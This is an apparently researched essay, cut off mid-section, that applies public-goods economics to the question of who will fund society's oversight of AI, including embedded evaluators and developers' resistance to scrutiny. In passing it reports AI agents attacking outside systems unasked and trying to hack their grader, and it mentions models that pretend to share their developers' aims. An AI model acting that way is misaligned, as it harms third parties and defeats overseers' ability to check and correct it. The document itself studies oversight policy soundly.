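# Whether Governments, AI Developers or Other Large Stakeholders Will Pay for Society's Oversight of AI

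## What large stakeholders are being asked to pay for

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, said it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate those models from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that independent evaluation has no settled system of funding, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes Anthropic's view that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Neither kind of funding exists yet, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, so for now Anthropic is paying its own evaluator.

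AI oversight means finding out what AI systems and their owners do, and correcting them when something goes wrong. Developers do a good deal of it on their own products, and governments, non-profit evaluators and academics do some of the rest. Much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing towards it, which makes it harder to settle who will pay.

### Public goods and stakes

Economists call something a public good when one person can use it without using it up and its supplier cannot easily keep it from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* traces both conditions to a 1954 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. Standard examples are radio broadcasts, national defence and clean air. A published finding about a dangerous AI model is also a public good. If an evaluator shows that a model will help a stranger break into a hospital's network, every hospital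 and competing developer can use the warning, including those that contributed nothing.

Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others. David Hume described it around 1740 using the example of neighbours draining a meadow they share. Two neighbours can agree to do it, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but a thousand will probably never manage it, since each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

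Suppose an investigation costs $10 million and is worth $1,000 to each of 50,000 businesses, or $50 million in total. A business that contributes $1,000 funds a ten-thousandth of the investigation, which returns ten cents to that business, so none of them pays. But an insurer that expects the investigation to save it $12 million in claims will pay the whole bill, and the businesses will benefit for free.

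The insurer differs from the rest in its stake, meaning how much a public good is worth to one actor rather than to everyone together. A large stakeholder has a sizeable share of the total stake in oversight. For AI, the candidates are governments, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), dominant firms in other industries, insurers and major donors. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) calls a group "privileged" if it has at least one member like the insurer.

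A few actors may also find it worthwhile to pay jointly even if nobody else joins in. They then have a free-rider problem among themselves. They also have little leverage over outsiders who free-ride because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes, they cannot punish them by stopping work without hurting themselves.

The textbook remedy is for the state to pay through taxes, since voters who decide together whether all of them will pay cannot free ride. This works within one country, but AI developers sell across borders, and a government that pays to find a flaw in a widely used model also protects foreigners it cannot tax. Like other large stakeholders, a government therefore has to decide whether its own share of the benefit justifies the cost.

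### Why obedient AI would not be enough

Owners of AI systems have their own reasons to want those systems to follow instructions. A bank, for example, will pay to make sure its trading software does. If society needed only obedience from AI, most oversight would be an ordinary business cost.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that society needs much more. They start with two reasons why economies and states serve ordinary people. The first is that people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems need people to do the work, pay taxes and staff the police. They think the second reason is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need its people.

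In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and wages have made up around 60% for over a century. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their labour. If AI systems do the work instead, most people lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what the economy produces. This can happen without any owner wanting it, because firms that keep humans in charge of every decision will lose ground to firms that don't.

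Governments similarly depend on their citizens. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has to keep them productive and tolerably content, while one funded by oil revenue has less need to listen to them. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, and rulers know it, which gives citizens some protection. An AI security force that obeyed its owner perfectly would remove that protection, so in this case a more obedient model would leave citizens worse off.

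Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one part of society, such as the state, would correct another, such as the economy. Companies that profit from AI can spend their profits on lobbying. If the state hands out AI-generated wealth, citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it. The drift away from human interests can therefore continue even if every AI system is aligned (pursues its designers' intentions) and does what its owner asks.

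This argument rests on mechanisms and should be weighed accordingly. The wage share that Kulveit and colleagues cite has been stable, and they admit that many of these systems have no outside reference point from which to measure drift. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies an assumption they share, explicitly or not, that AI progress continues uninterrupted alongside gradual human disempowerment. If progress stalls, employers and governments will still need people, and much of the danger recedes. But the case for society-wide oversight can rest on a weaker claim, which seems hard to dispute, that some effects of AI come from thousands of systems acting together and no test of a single product will detect them.

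### What oversight capacity consists of

Oversight capacity is the people, tools, access and institutions that let a society find out what AI systems and their owners do, and correct it. The benefits of some parts spread much more widely than those of others.

Testing a model includes red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Test results are non-rival, meaning that one reader's use takes nothing from another's, and a result costs the same to produce whether one regulator reads it or two hundred do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that other companies can adopt published safety techniques and that detailed public analyses of risk improve "the quality of societal oversight".

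Test results are a public good only if they are published, and an evaluator's contract with a developer can prevent that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats excluding people from a good as a problem of technology, not logic. Cable companies, for instance, found a way to charge for television. Contracts can similarly keep test results private. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic later gave up any veto over the findings of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, though it can still require narrowly defined redactions. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need its approval to publish anything.

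The public gets some of the benefit whatever the contract says, because a developer that quietly repairs a flaw makes people safer even if they never hear about it. But the developer keeps what it learned, which a rival whose model has the same flaw could have used.

Incident investigations are the clearest example of work that produces lessons others could use. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that take actions on their own) attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. METR published an investigation. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own, which a company can do only if it knows what happened. But the company that first holds the evidence is usually the one with the most to lose from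 releasing it.

Oversight after deployment means tracking how AI affects the people who use it. Kulveit and colleagues ask for stronger monitoring of running systems and their influence on users, and for measures of how common and how deep relationships between people and AI have become. Outsiders can run surveys, but developers hold the conversations, and Anthropic withholds customer data even from METR's staff. There are good privacy reasons for this, but it makes this part of oversight the hardest for outside funders to provide.

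Tracking who gains power is closer to compiling national statistics. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. They would also track AI's role in lobbying, policy drafting and the security services. Once published, these figures would serve everyone equally, and they would not protect a particular product or reassure a particular customer, so it is difficult to name a company that would pay for them.

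Unlike findings, skilled staff cannot be shared freely, because an expert working inside one company cannot work inside another at the same time. METR has placed six employees at Anthropic, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. The expertise is also scarce. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how an evaluation can fail, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

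Legal access is the right to enter, ask questions, see records and publish. When this right is negotiated, the company can grant it to one evaluator and not to another. A right written into law is much closer to a public good, because every later investigator can rely on it without new legislation. Amodei's second essay asks for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

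### Checking a product and correcting a firm

A developer tests its product to find out whether it is fit to sell. Outsiders who might need to correct the developer have to know other things, including what it would prefer not to disclose. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei wrote in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

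Embedded evaluators are an attempt to close that gap. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei explains that they can check in detail whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims. Anthropic compares them with bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks because a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic reports that Anthropic itself calls the parallel imperfect. One important difference is that a bank examiner answers to a regulator, while METR's six employees came in by agreement with the company they examine. CNA also reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

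The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs have already fallen short of their promise of employee-like access, because they have intellectual property to hide and full access is expensive and annoying. He also doubts that a legal duty to publish risk reports would bind a company set on gaming it. These are a critic's judgements, but Anthropic's list of exclusions, which covers customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, supports the one about access. Amodei, whom he quotes, also sees limits to voluntary arrangements, saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

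Still, a firm can gain by paying for outsiders to study it. Amodei says that job candidates, and sometimes customers, reward visible safety practices, and that competitors then copy those practices. The firm's interest aligns with the public's as long as the findings are likely to be reassuring, or at least bearable.

### Three questions about any payer

An actor has reason to pay for oversight alone only if its own stake is larger than the cost. The world's stake in avoiding a disaster could be enormous even if no single actor's share of it exceeds that cost. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, which gives a rough idea of the scale of one part of the work.

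Stakeholders that pay for oversight now may not keep paying, because their stakes change with a company's finances, a government's priorities or a donor's interests. Oversight that depends on one payer shrinks when that payer's stake does. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state that draws its revenue from AI profits instead of its citizens' work has less reason to protect those citizens' influence. Its stake in this kind of oversight could therefore fall just as the need for it grows.

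The oversight that Anthropic supports may not match what others need. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wants mandatory third-party testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. All four are serious, and testers can check for each of them one model at a time. But these tests would not measure what share of corporate decisions AI systems now make. Anthropic's published policy framework also calls for government investment in society's resilience, so the company recognizes needs beyond testing models, but it leaves governments to pay for them.

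This kind of mismatch can arise without bad faith, because payers look into what worries them. A second kind concerns what evaluators find and publish. The Straits Times describes a public letter in which more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, addressed this problem. They asked that evaluators have no significant other business with frontier companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few entities, as relying on large stakeholders would do.

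Each kind of evidence on these questions has limits. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether any ministry or company fits them. Laboratory experiments put real people in the position of the member with the most to gain, but only for small sums and a short time. Statistics on alliances and industries cover real payers over many years, but nobody assigned the stakes at random, so other differences may explain the pattern. When one large funder withdraws, observers can see what depended on it, but only in that case. Field trials that vary who pays can isolate the payer's effect on findings, at least in the trade studied. Case histories record the terms and the disputes, but tend to cover memorable cases. Budgets, accounts and contracts show what people spend on AI oversight now, but give little indication of who will renew their funding.

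## Formal models: when one actor pays for a public good alone

When one insurer pays for a $10 million investigation because it will save $12 million, everyone who benefits belongs to what Olson called a privileged group. If two insurers would each save $6 million instead, neither will pay alone, but the investigation collapses if either pulls out, so they have reason to bargain. Olson called this an intermediate group, in which one member's refusal noticeably cuts the supply or raises the cost for the rest. If there are no insurers and 50,000 businesses would each gain $1,000, the group is latent, because nobody would notice whether a particular business had paid. Wikisum's *The logic of collective action*, a set of anonymous reading notes on Olson's 1965 book, gives all three definitions.

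The political scientist Russell Hardin tied the distinction to a number he called k, the size of a subgroup that just barely gains by paying for everybody. With one insurer k is 1, with two it is 2, and with only the businesses it is 10,000. According to Wikisum's summary of Hardin, a group is privileged whenever k is 1, however many members it has. American sugar growers are a standard example. There are about 13,000 of them, but a UC San Diego lecture calls them privileged because a few are very large. If the domestic price of sugar is 10 cents a pound above the world price, each consumer loses about $10 a year, and the average grower gains about $200,000.

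Olson himself put more weight on the number of members. In *collective action*, his entry for an economics dictionary, Olson (2008) considers groups whose members have equal stakes. In a group of two, each member gets half the benefit of whatever it spends for the group, and each can see what the other does. Ten members get a tenth each, and a million get a millionth. As the group grows, bargaining eventually stops, because one member's refusal to contribute no longer changes what the others want to do. Large groups that do organise have usually found what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward or punish people individually according to whether they have paid. Taxes are one kind, and American farm organisations found another when they began deducting their dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives pay.

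The frontier developers are few enough to bargain with one another. The people whom AI affects are a latent group, so they need a tax or something that works like one to fund oversight, unless a large stakeholder pays for it.

### How much a single payer supplies

An investigation either happens or it doesn't, so one member willing to pay for it provides all the group needs. Most oversight can be done in larger or smaller amounts. More testing is better than less, for example, but each extra month tends to find less than the month before.

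In a simple model, an actor with stake v gets a benefit of v ln G from a total supply G of the public good, where ln is the natural logarithm, and each unit costs its buyer 1. One more unit is then worth v/G to that actor, so it keeps buying while v/G is more than 1 and stops when G equals v.

Suppose one actor has a stake of 40, two have stakes of 10, and forty have stakes of 1, for a total of 100. The largest actor buys the 40 units it wants. Another unit would then be worth a quarter of its cost to each actor with a stake of 10 and a fortieth of its cost to each actor with a stake of 1, so none of them buys anything. The two actors with stakes of 10 can't end up sharing the cost either. If they bought 10 units between them, the largest would buy only 30, so the total would still be 40 and they would have gained nothing for their money.

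One more unit is worth 100/G to the group and costs 1, so the efficient supply, which counts everyone's benefit, is 100 units. The group gets only 40, because nobody buys the forty-first unit, although it would be worth almost 2.5 to the group.

Olson made the same argument with demand curves. The party with the highest demand buys the amount it wants, and everyone else automatically receives that amount and has no reason to add to it. He called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". In the example, an actor with 40% of the total stake pays 100% of the cost. Olson adds that the result is less extreme once the payer's budget is considered, but that the burden tends to remain lopsided, for instance in military alliances such as NATO, which he had studied with Richard Zeckhauser.

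*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, proves that when a system's reliability depends on total effort, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. The result holds for any benefit with diminishing returns. Varian had in mind programmers and administrators whose combined effort keeps a computer system secure, which is about as near as this literature comes to AI oversight.

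With the logarithm, the fraction of the efficient amount that gets supplied equals the largest actor's share of the total stake, here 40%. Other benefit curves give different fractions. If the benefit were 2v√G, so that returns diminish more slowly, the same payer would supply only 16% of the efficient amount. If it were v(1 − e^(−G/10)), which flattens out after a few dozen units, the payer would supply 60%. A single payer therefore comes closer to the efficient amount when a modest amount of checking finds most of the problems than when further checking keeps finding many more. Nobody has measured which of these curves describes the search for dangerous behaviour in AI models.

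The size of the public does not affect how much the payer buys. If another forty people with stakes of 1 joined the group, the efficient supply would rise to 140, but the actual supply would stay at 40. Supply does depend on the payer's own stake. If that stake fell from 40 to 8, the two actors with stakes of 10 would become the largest and would supply 10 units between them. The group's total stake would fall by about a third, and its supply by three quarters.

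### Pooling, matching and waiting

Pooled funding, which Anthropic has suggested for the long term, can leave the pool's members worse off. Suppose all the smaller actors form a fund that acts on their combined stake of 60. The fund wants 60 units and the largest actor wants only 40, so the largest actor stops paying. Supply rises from 40 to 60, but the fund's members now pay for all of it. In the example, their net benefit falls from about 221 when they were free-riding to 186, so they have little reason to set up the fund.

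Matching works better. If the smaller actors promise to cover a third of the cost of every unit, the largest actor faces a price of two thirds and buys 60 units. It spends 40, as before, and they spend 20. Everyone gains, provided the smaller actors split their share in proportion to their stakes. This fits the research surveyed by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, which includes Varian's proof that two contributors can both gain by subsidising each other's payments. Later work found that small matching grants always help everyone if everyone is a contributor, and sometimes help when some are not. But the forty-two free riders have to organise the subsidy, which is itself a public good for them.

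The order in which actors commit also matters. Varian shows that when one actor can move first and the other can see what it did, the supply is never higher than when they choose simultaneously, and may be lower. The largest actor can commit to paying nothing and leave the runner-up to pay. In the logarithmic example, it gains from doing this if the runner-up's stake is more than about 37% of its own. With stakes of 40 and 10, it would not gain, because it would get only 10 units, but it would gain if the runner-up's stake were 20. If two governments have similar stakes in AI safety, the more interested one may therefore have a reason to refuse to pay first, and the good would then reach only the level that the other wants. If the less interested one refuses first, the supply doesn't fall, because the other still pays for the higher level it wants.

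In Varian's model, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays, but it would be more efficient for the actor with the lowest cost to do the work. A developer already has its own models, logs and engineers, so it can presumably test more cheaply than a government can. But if the government's stake is large enough, it will do the testing at a higher cost while the developer free-rides. Varian's remedy is to fine the lowest-cost actor if the system fails, by an amount equal to the losses that the failure imposes on others, so that this actor weighs those losses as its own.

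### Budgets, and the model of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian

The example so far leaves out wealth, since a dollar is worth the same to every actor no matter how much money it has left. The standard model with budgets comes from *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). Each actor divides its wealth between private consumption and a gift to the public good. It cares about its own consumption and the total of all gifts, and it treats the others' gifts as fixed. The main assumption is that actors want more of both private consumption and the public good as they get richer.

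Under these conditions there is always exactly one equilibrium, meaning one set of gifts in which nobody wants to change their own gift. Cornes and Hartley (2003) explain why in *Aggregative Public Good Games*. Each actor would want to contribute a certain amount of any given total. This amount falls as the total rises, and reaches zero when the total reaches what they call the actor's dropout value. The sum of these amounts also falls as the total rises, so it can equal the total at only one point. They also define an actor's standalone value, which is what it would supply if nobody else gave anything.

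Suppose two actors have wealth of 95 and 85, and each likes to spend a fifth of its resources, including what the other contributes, on the public good. In equilibrium they give 15 and 5, for a total of 20, and each keeps 80 for itself.

If 5 moves from the richer giver to the poorer, each has 90, gives 10 and keeps 80, and the total given is still 20. This illustrates the neutrality result, that transferring wealth among givers changes neither the total given nor what each keeps, as long as nobody loses more than it was giving. The recipient adds the whole transfer to its gift, and the loser cuts its gift by the same amount. Each then keeps as much as before and has the same public good, so neither has a reason to change its gift further.

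Taxes work the same way. If the state takes 5 from each giver and buys 10 units, private gifts fall from 15 and 5 to 10 and 0, and the total is again 20. Economists call this crowding out, and here it is one-for-one. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists it among the results that startled economists when the BBV paper appeared. According to *Public Goods*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, the offset is complete when the givers finance the state's contribution and keep giving afterwards.

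The result changes if the state taxes someone who was giving nothing. Suppose the giver has 100 and gives 20, while a free rider has 50. If the state takes 5 from the free rider and spends it on the good, the giver cuts its gift to 16 and the total rises to 21, so four fifths of the state's money has replaced private money. Once the state buys 25 units, the giver stops giving, and each further unit the state buys raises the total by one.

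If a developer pays for outside evaluation mainly because it wants the evaluation done, public money for the same work will largely replace the developer's money, at least until the public programme exceeds what the developer would have funded alone. The replacement may still be worthwhile, because a regulator that pays an evaluator may get franker findings than a developer would. The model leaves out this difference because it treats every unit of the good as identical.

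### Who drops out

In the version with two equally keen actors, each wants to spend the same fixed share, a, of its resources on the good (economists call these Cobb-Douglas preferences). The richer actor, with wealth W, supplies aW if it is alone. The other, with wealth w, treats that supply as an addition to its own resources and would like the total to be a(w + aW). It gives something only if this is more than the aW already supplied, which means w must be greater than (1 − a)W.

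When a, the share of their resources that actors want to devote to the good, is a fifth, anyone with less than 80% of the richest actor's wealth gives nothing. When a is 1%, the cut-off is 99%. The smaller a is, the closer an actor's wealth must be to the richest actor's before that actor gives anything, and no government or company devotes more than a very small share of its resources to overseeing AI.

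This result depends heavily on the assumption that all are equally keen. Without it, the richest actor may not be the one that pays. Suppose a donor with $10 billion wants to spend 10 per cent of it on oversight, and a state with $1,000 billion wants to spend 0.05 per cent. The donor's standalone value is $1 billion and the state's is $500 million, so the donor pays for everything and the state, though a hundred times richer, pays nothing.

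The model also implies that inequality can increase giving. If wealth shifts between the actors with 95 and 85 until they have 110 and 70, the poorer one stops giving, and the richer one gives 22, more than the 20 they gave together. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Ley, 1996) shows with diagrams that concentrating wealth in this way can raise total welfare, at least for a small shift beyond the point where the poorer actor stops giving. Faias and colleagues describe a stronger result, in which everyone can gain. If two free riders each give $1 to the only contributor, the contributor spends part of the $2 on the good, and all three gain if the increase is worth more than $1 to each free rider. The free riders have to act together, since neither would make the transfer alone.

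Actors in the model can spend their wealth only on consumption and public goods. The model leaves out the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which wealth also buys lobbyists and influence over the regulator. It is therefore not enough reason to let AI companies grow rich and trust them to pay for oversight.

### Where these results break

*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that the model, taken literally, predicts that the fraction of people who give to charity shrinks to zero as an economy grows. This is plainly false. Ley puts reported donations in the United States at about 2% of GDP. Andreoni concluded that the model has little if any predictive power unless it includes other motives for giving.

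His own later suggestion, summarised by Faias and colleagues, is that people get a "warm glow" from giving, a satisfaction separate from what the gift achieves. A tax that pays for the same good doesn't provide the glow, so givers don't treat it as a perfect substitute and don't cut their gifts dollar for dollar. Transfers between two people also stop being neutral, and total supply rises if the money moves towards the more altruistic one, who cares more about the good than about the glow. A major donor to AI safety may well feel this glow. For a firm, the counterpart is a private return such as a better reputation, which makes its spending an impure public good.

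Price changes can also alter the results of the simple model, which assumes that a dollar always buys the same amount of the good, whoever spends it and however much others buy. Faias and colleagues review several papers by Antonio Villanacci and Unal Zenginobuz that model many private goods and diminishing returns to production. In these models, government purchases shift relative prices and therefore people's real incomes, so a public programme can change how much of the good is supplied, and a transfer between givers and free riders can raise or lower the total. In AI oversight, the scarce input is skilled evaluators. A government that hires a hundred of them will probably raise what others pay for evaluators, so some private budgets will buy less evaluation even if no donor or company cuts its spending.

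The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's income. Barbieri and Malueg drop this assumption in *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* and find that when incomes are private, crowding out can be one-for-one, smaller, or larger. This seriously limits the theory's use in forecasting how developers would react to public funding, because outsiders seldom know what a private company can afford or what a test costs it.

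Some theorists instead change the rules that actors follow. In Robert Sugden's model, as Faias and colleagues report, people follow a norm of reciprocity, under which you are obliged to give likewise if others give what you think they should. The outcome is efficient if everyone agrees on what each should give, but people provide too little of the good if they disagree.

### When contributions don't add up

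All of this assumes that contributions add up, so that ten units from one actor count the same as one unit from each of ten. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) describes how many public goods work differently. Only the largest single contribution counts for a best-shot good, and only the smallest counts for a weakest-link good. Varian illustrates the difference with the defence of a city. Efforts add up if the wall's strength depends on the total work put into it. The smallest effort decides the outcome if attackers will come over at the lowest point, and the largest decides it if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

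Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to the additive one, with the actor that has the highest benefit-cost ratio contributing alone. This is right for stakes of 40 and 10, where the group gets 40 units. With stakes of 40 and 20, there is a second equilibrium in which the actor with the smaller stake supplies 20 units and the other supplies none, because the other could improve on those 20 units only by paying for a better effort from scratch. So when two stakes are close, the actor with less at stake may be the one that pays.

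A privileged group has an actor whose stake is large enough that it will pay for the good alone. One actor can't do this for a weakest-link good, because everyone's benefit depends on the smallest effort. Suppose each of the forty-three actors in the running example must make its own effort. None gains by doing more than the least careful actor. Those with a stake of 1 won't go above 1 unit, so nobody will. The outcome may be even worse, because any lower level of effort shared by all the actors is also an equilibrium. The efficient level is about 2.3 units each. The largest actor's stake of 40 doesn't help as long as it spends money only on its own effort.

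| Rule | What counts | Voluntary supply, stakes of 40, 10, 10 and forty of 1 | Efficient supply | Parts of AI oversight that resemble it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Total of all efforts | 40 | 100 | Red-teaming hours, incident tracking, surveys of users |
| Best-shot | Largest effort | 40 | 100 | Working out a new test, explaining an incident |
| Weakest-link | Smallest effort | At most 1 each | About 2.3 each | Containing agents, securing model weights, rules that differ between countries |

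The last column is a judgement, since no theorem determines which type of public good each part of oversight is. A good method for detecting a model that pretends to share its developers' aims looks like a best-shot good, because once someone has published it, a second-best method adds little. One rich and interested actor may be enough to fund this kind of work, but will still tend to fund less of it than everyone together would want. Hours spent looking for flaws add up, though with diminishing returns.

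Containment is closer to a weakest link. In 2026, Hugging Face's own precautions mattered less than another company's failure to keep its agents in bounds. Laws are partly like this too, if developers can move work to the country with the least demanding rules. In such cases, a generous payer changes little unless it also pays for the laggards or someone compels them to do more. Varian finds that simple strict liability, under which whoever causes the failure compensates the others, doesn't in general produce efficient effort in the weakest-link case. A negligence rule does. Under that rule, a court sets a standard of due care, and only an actor that falls below it has to pay. The standard also gives everyone a common level to match, so they are less likely to settle on a low one.

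Varian shows that when actors value reliability equally but have different costs of effort, adding actors makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort, and less reliable if it depends on whoever makes the least effort. This is because each new actor might have lower costs than all the others, which would raise the total, or higher costs, which would lower the minimum. A world with thirty frontier developers might therefore have better research on testing but worse containment than a world with three.

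### Whether large groups are as helpless as Olson thought

Olson believed larger groups fall further short of what they need and are less likely to get anything. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, dispute this. They model several groups competing for a prize, with each group's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. The prize may be public within the group, such as a law all members favor, or private, such as money they must divide.

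The outcome depends on how quickly the cost of each extra unit of effort rises. Olson in effect assumed that an individual's tenth unit costs no more than the first. Esteban and Ray think this is plausible for a firm that can borrow at a fixed rate, but much less so for people who give their own time, because a day has only 24 hours. Suppose that the total cost of effort rises with its square, so that doubling your effort doubles the cost of the next hour. If the prize is a fixed sum of money, each member of a group twice as large stands to gain half as much and works roughly half as hard, so the group's total effort is about the same. If costs rise faster than that, the larger group puts in more effort even for a purely private prize. If the prize is a public good, nobody's share shrinks as the group grows, and the larger group puts in more effort whenever each extra unit costs more than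 the last.

Esteban and Ray's result weakens Olson's claim about latent groups more than his claim about privileged ones. They explicitly exclude members who might be prepared to pay for everything alone, and they assume that everyone in a group is identical. Their result also depends on the first bit of participation being almost effortless. That may be true of signing a petition, but an ordinary citizen needs days of study before saying anything useful about a technical report on a frontier model.

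But rising costs do change the running example. If each actor's cost is half the square of its effort, every actor contributes in proportion to its stake. The largest actor supplies 4 units, the two middling ones 1 each, and the forty small ones a tenth of a unit each, for a total of 10. The largest actor now provides 40% of the effort, which matches its share of the total stake, but it still bears 87% of the cost because each additional unit costs more than the last.

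The exploitation result is strongest when contributions are money from organisations that can raise more of it on much the same terms. Governments and large AI companies fit that description about as well as any organisation does. When contributions are hours of people's time, as in campaigning for a law or reporting what a chatbot did to a relative, small actors may do a fair amount of the work themselves.

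## Formal models: what a paying actor chooses to oversee

Whoever pays for oversight chooses what kind to buy, such as testing a chatbot for hacking skills or tracing its developer's lobbying, before there are any findings to influence. The models so far leave out this choice because they treat oversight as a single good that somebody buys more or less of.

### Public goods that also serve the buyer

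A company that pays to find flaws in its AI model gets a better product, and everyone else gets a safer one. Economists call a good with both private and public benefits an impure public good. *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 1984) presents the original model, in which each unit yields a fixed amount of private benefit and a fixed amount of public benefit, and the buyer can't purchase them separately. The buyer keeps buying until the price of another unit equals the combined value it places on that unit's private and public benefits. It doesn't take into account what the public benefit is worth to everyone else.

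In the logarithmic model from the previous section, a developer with a stake of 30 in testing that costs 1 a unit buys 30 units. If each unit also brings in extra sales worth 0.25, a unit effectively costs 0.75 and the developer buys 40, so the public gets a third more testing. This works only for tests that customers care about. A study of how the developer influences elections won't sell any subscriptions, so its effective cost doesn't fall.

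Cornes and Sandler also show that a private return can reverse crowding out. Suppose the government buys 10 units of testing. If nothing else changes, the developer cuts its own purchases from 40 to 30, and the total stays at 40. But the programme might lead customers to ask for test results, which would raise the developer's private return on each unit to 0.5. The developer would then buy 50 units, for a total of 60. Their example is NATO, where nuclear weapons deter attacks on every ally while conventional forces mostly protect the country that fields them. When the alliance's strategy requires both, one ally's spending can make another's more useful, so the second ally has less reason to cut back.

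When there are several public goods, voluntary payment tends to produce the wrong mix as well as too little in total. *Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) gives an example with two people and two goods. One person cares twice as much about the first good as about the second, and the other has the opposite preference. If the first person has 90% of the income, she pays for both goods and buys twice as much of the first as of the second. Another dollar spent on the first good would then be worth about $1.22 to the two of them together, while another dollar spent on the second would be worth $1.89. Both people could gain, with no increase in total spending, if some of the money were moved to the second good and she received some compensation.

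If the two have equal incomes, each pays only for their favourite kind of oversight and the mix is right, though there is still too little of both kinds. This suggests that several payers with different worries are better than one, even if none is impartial, as long as someone with money cares about each kind of oversight.

### When the developer would rather not be watched

The richest interested party wants less of some kinds of oversight. The following figures illustrate an extension of the earlier model to two components of oversight and do not come from the literature.

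The first component is testing for accidents that would damage the whole industry, such as an AI agent shutting down a power grid. The developer has the largest stake, 30 out of a total of 100. It buys 30 units, which is 30% of the efficient amount.

The other component is scrutiny of the developer's growing influence over politics, the press and its customers. Everyone else's stakes again add up to 100, but the largest, held by a foundation, is only 10. Each unit of scrutiny costs the developer 2 in lost contracts and unwelcome laws, so its stake is negative and it buys none. The foundation buys 10 units, so society gets three times as much accident testing as scrutiny, although the two are equally valuable to society.

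The developer may also pay to prevent scrutiny. It can refuse access, hire away the researchers or lobby to narrow a disclosure law. Suppose cancelling b units costs it b²/4, so each unit costs more to cancel than the last, and it cancels 4. The foundation must then buy 14 units to get the 10 it wants. Together they spend 18, and 10 units of scrutiny remain. If the foundation has only 10 to spend, 6 units remain.

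*On the Private Provision of Contentious Public Characteristics* (Cornes and Rübbelke, 2012) extends the standard model to this kind of contest, where some people like a public good and others can pay to reduce it. Examples include wind farms and Sweden's wolves, which reindeer herders don't want. Spending on both sides at once is never efficient. If a supporter and an opponent face the same unit costs and each receives the same extra income, they can spend all of it opposing each other, leaving the public good and their private consumption unchanged.

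Cornes and Rübbelke also point out that because the good harms some people, economists can no longer presume there is too little of it. A developer could reasonably make the same argument about scrutiny. In the illustration, the efficient amount is 100 units if the developer's losses don't count and about 33 if they do, so 10 units is too few either way. Society should probably count a leaked trade secret as a real loss, but not the developer's reduced ability to pressure a regulator.

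A developer may sometimes gain from scrutiny. An honest company gains if an outsider clears it of a false suspicion, and any company gains from scrutiny of its competitors, though this second gain shrinks as competitors disappear.

### What happens as one firm grows

An AI disaster would probably hurt every developer, through new restrictions or lost customers. A developer with a tenth of the market would bear about a tenth of the industry's losses, so it has little reason to spend money preventing them, while one with most of the market would bear most of the losses. On this argument, market concentration is good for safety because it creates the large stakeholder that Olson's theory requires.

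But a larger firm also has more influence to protect. To quantify both effects, suppose that the industry holds 60 of the 100 units of stake in preventing accidents, divided by market share, and the public holds the rest in individual amounts too small to matter. A leader with half the market then has a stake of 30, as before. Suppose also that its loss from each unit of scrutiny rises with the square of its market share, reaching 2 when it has half the market, and that the foundation has a budget of 10. The last column shows the benefits of testing and scrutiny to society minus all spending, including spending on obstruction. It excludes the leader's losses from scrutiny.

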